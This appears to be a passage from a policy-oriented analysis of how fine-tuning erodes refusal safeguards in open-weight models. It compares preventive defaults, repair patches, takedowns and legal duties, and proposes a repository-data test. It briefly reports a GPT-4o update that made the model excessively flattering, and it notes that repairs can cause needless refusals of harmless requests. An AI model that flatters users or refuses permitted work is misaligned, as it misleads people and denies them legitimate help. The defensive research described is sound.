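Most people who damage a model's safety by accident use standard software with its default settings, so the makers of that software could lower u by changing those settings. Asif and Amiri (2026) describe a possible new default in *RefusalGuard*. Their method leaves the original weights unchanged and learns small edits to the model's internal activity. Before training, it finds the patterns of activity associated with refusing. Training then penalizes edits that disturb those patterns and leaves the rest of the activity free to change.

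In a stress test with deliberately harmful training examples, Llama and Gemma models fine-tuned this way complied with at most 3% of harmful requests, compared with about 70% after ordinary LoRA. But the Llama model got only 67% of school mathematics problems right, compared with 76% after LoRA. Someone building a mathematics tutor is unlikely to give up nine percentage points of accuracy for refusals they never think about, so the method would probably spread only as a default, and even then some users would switch it off.

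The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Seth and colleagues compared many safer fine-tuning methods on the same tests. With one method, listed as SafeGrad/Vaccine, a Llama model scored 8.9 points higher on mathematics and 10.1 points higher on legal questions than after ordinary fine-tuning. Seven other methods barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and failed to carry over between model families. Each result comes from a single run, but differences this large suggest that toolmakers should test a new default on every model family they support.

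### Repairing models afterwards

Repair methods raise v. The simplest in Seth and colleagues' comparison is a weight patch, which takes the change that extra safety training makes to a model's weights and adds it to the damaged model. This takes seconds, whereas safer fine-tuning repeats the whole job, which takes hours and requires the original training data. A slower repair retrains the damaged model to avoid harmful answers.

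The table gives average refusal rates for three Llama models that fine-tuning had badly damaged.

| Model and training data | Original | After ordinary fine-tuning | Weight patch | Retraining against harmful answers | Safer fine-tuning instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 82.8% | 93.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 98.6% | 95.0% |
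| 3 billion parameters, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 99.1% | 89.0% |

With a 10-point margin, the patch makes both larger models intact again but narrowly fails with the smaller one. Retraining succeeds with all three. But a refusal rate well above the original's may mean that the model has also begun to refuse harmless requests, and Seth and colleagues warn against treating a high rate as proof of safety. One repair method also reduced a model's mathematics score to zero.

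A repository with thousands of damaged models would need a patch that works for a whole family. Han and Takahashi made one for each of the two small base models whose published derivatives they had tested. They compared each base model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, which took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. They then turned the difference into a small file that users can attach to any derivative of that model and later remove.

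The Llama derivatives had lost an average of 4.9 points for safety, and the patch added 8.5, making them safer than the original. On an overall score that also covered cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability, they recovered 55% of their loss. The Qwen derivatives recovered 36%, and their safety gains came with a larger increase in needless refusals and a greater loss of general ability than Llama's. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with a reusable adapter that needs a brief adjustment for each new task, and reports fewer harmful responses with little loss of performance.

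Fitting the repair to each model can reduce the side effects. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, strengthen the original model's refusal signal only in the part of the network most active on harmful requests. They repaired five published medical, legal and financial models. Compliance with harmful requests in the model's own field fell by more than 10 points in four of them, and in a financial version of Gemma it fell from 71.83% to 7.04%. Needless refusals rose by 0.2 points on average, compared with 7.5 to 94 points for five other methods. But someone has to choose the settings for each model, which would be slow across a repository.

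A successful patch raises v only if people build on the repaired version, so an unused repair of a popular degraded model barely helps the family. If a fifth of the derivations from degraded parents included a repair and half of the repairs worked, v would be 0.1, the value in the example.

Repair lowers the degraded share much more when it is the last step of fine-tuning, before anyone uploads the model. It then fixes both new and inherited damage, so it lowers u and raises v. Suppose fine-tuning software ran a repair by default and half of the repairs worked. In the example, u would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and v would rise from zero to 0.5. The long-run degraded share would drop from 50% to 13%, well below the 25% that comes from halving u or doubling s alone. The share in the first generation would halve to 10%. Seth and colleagues also consider the person who fine-tuned the model best placed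 to measure and repair the damage.

### Takedowns, delisting and legal duties

Penalties depend on repositories, the few accounts that make most of the compressed copies, and lawmakers. Most degraded models probably face a penalty far below the example's 0.4. To reach that figure through takedowns, a repository would have to delete half of all degraded models before each had produced a fifth of the successors it otherwise would. It would also have to find them, and Casper and colleagues note that platforms struggle to identify models that break their rules and that nobody yet has the infrastructure to test thousands of different models cheaply.

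Distribution is more concentrated than production. 10a Labs found that one account, mradermacher, made 36% of the compressed copies of models without safeguards. Asking such accounts to screen what they copy would do less damage than closing them, because some also copy many models with their safeguards intact.

Delisting could affect application developers even more. Among the applications 10a Labs found, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. 10a Labs concludes that developers respond more to how easy a model is to use than to how many models exist. But an application isn't a derivative, so delisting may reduce harm without raising s much.

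The law could put duties on developers or on distributors. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), a CTC Sentinel article on terrorist use of AI, recommends that developers test the durability of a model's safeguards before releasing its weights, and that legal obligations extend along the supply chain to the companies that run models for customers. Testing before release could lower u if developers acted on the results. Obligations on hosting companies would restrict use of degraded models already in circulation, but wouldn't reach people who run a model on their own computer.

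### Is prevention or distribution the better target?

The main argument for prevention is that nobody can recall published weights. Hadley points out that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it reversed an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It couldn't do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say had over 3 million downloads a month. Penalties that start after release always miss some copies, and preventing the damage avoids having to find them.

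One argument for acting on distribution is that a repository can delete or delist a model today, while better technical safeguards depend on further research. Bengio and colleagues call the safeguards for open-weight models immature. According to Casper and colleagues, developers can at most hope to make harmful modification burdensome, since enough further training can change any model.

Prevention is also limited because released weights remain available, including those of older, more fragile base models. If half of all derivations switch to a new model with a u of 0.05 and the other half stay with a model whose u is 0.2, the average u falls only to 0.125. People who want to remove safeguards would have a reason to stay with the old model, so most of those who switch might be people who cause damage by accident.

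The case for prevention is stronger when developers damage safeguards by accident, because moderators rarely notice the resulting models and the developers have no reason to resist a better default. Restricting distribution is more practical against people who remove safeguards deliberately, at least until safeguards last much longer. These people can ignore a safer tool, but they still depend on others to find, copy and host their models.

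### What restrictions cost legitimate users

Any of these measures can make open models less useful. Casper and colleagues credit open weights with spreading research and power more widely, citing DeepSeek's R1, which let independent researchers study the safety of a nearly state-of-the-art model. Filtering denies knowledge to biologists as well as would-be attackers. It is even harder to apply to programming because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, legitimate users and people planning cyberattacks use the same coding skills.

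Restricting all modification equally would not lower the degraded share. If a licence or a fee halved the number of derivations of every kind, u and s would stay the same, and so would q. The restriction would halve the number of degraded models, but also the number of medical assistants, translations and research tools.

Screening is more selective, but the number of intact models it blocks for each degraded one depends on how common degradation is. Suppose a test blocks 90% of degraded uploads and wrongly blocks 10% of intact ones. If 20% of uploads are degraded, then out of every 1,000 the test blocks 180 degraded models and 80 intact ones. If only 2% are degraded, it blocks 18 degraded models and 98 intact ones. Successful prevention therefore makes strict screening harder to justify, unless the test becomes more accurate or uploaders can appeal.

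### Testing the prediction with repository data

Model families differ in how often fine-tuning damages them and in how people treat the damaged models, so researchers could check whether u and s affect the share as the theory predicts. At equilibrium without restoration, q = u/s, and therefore

log q = log u − log s.

Across families, the degraded share should be proportional to u and inversely proportional to s. The load is sq = u, so it shouldn't depend on s. The pattern will be different if most families are too young to be at equilibrium. The table compares the two cases, using the example's starting values and today's family trees for the young families.

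| Families | Change in log share per unit of log u | Change in log share per unit of log s | Change in log load per unit of log s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At equilibrium | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| As young as today's | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The conjecture that q depends more on u than on s would fail in the first case and hold in the second.

To run the test, researchers would save a random sample of each family's models on the day of upload, before moderators could remove any. Testing each model against its parent and its base model would give u, v and q. Counting successors over the following year would give s. Uploaders don't always name the parent, but Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct family trees from the weights alone. The researchers would have to judge about 1.2 million answers for 40 families, with 100 models per family and 288 harmful requests per model, plus the answers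 from parents outside the sample.

The penalty, s, would be the hardest quantity to measure. If the intact models in a family had 100 successors and an equal number of degraded models had 60, the estimate of s would be 0.4, give or take about 0.2. Random error this large would make the share look less sensitive to the penalty than it is. It would also create a false link between s and the load when the load is calculated as s times q, because the same error would enter both. Both effects make a family at equilibrium look like a young one. Researchers could correct for this by estimating s from two separate groups of models in each family and checking how closely the estimates agree.

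Families where s is no larger than u would have to be left out, because their long-run share is 100% regardless of the exact values. Families with frequent repair or many fresh starts from the base model would need the fuller formulas. Popularity could also distort the results, because a well-known model may attract both more deliberate removal of safeguards and more attention from moderators.

A repository could avoid that last problem by choosing families at random and doubling the penalty on their degraded models. In a family at equilibrium with u at 0.2 and s at 0.4, the degraded share of new models should fall from 50% to 33% in the next generation, then to 27%, and eventually to 25%. In a family with only a base model and its direct derivatives, the share should stay at 20% until people start building on those derivatives.
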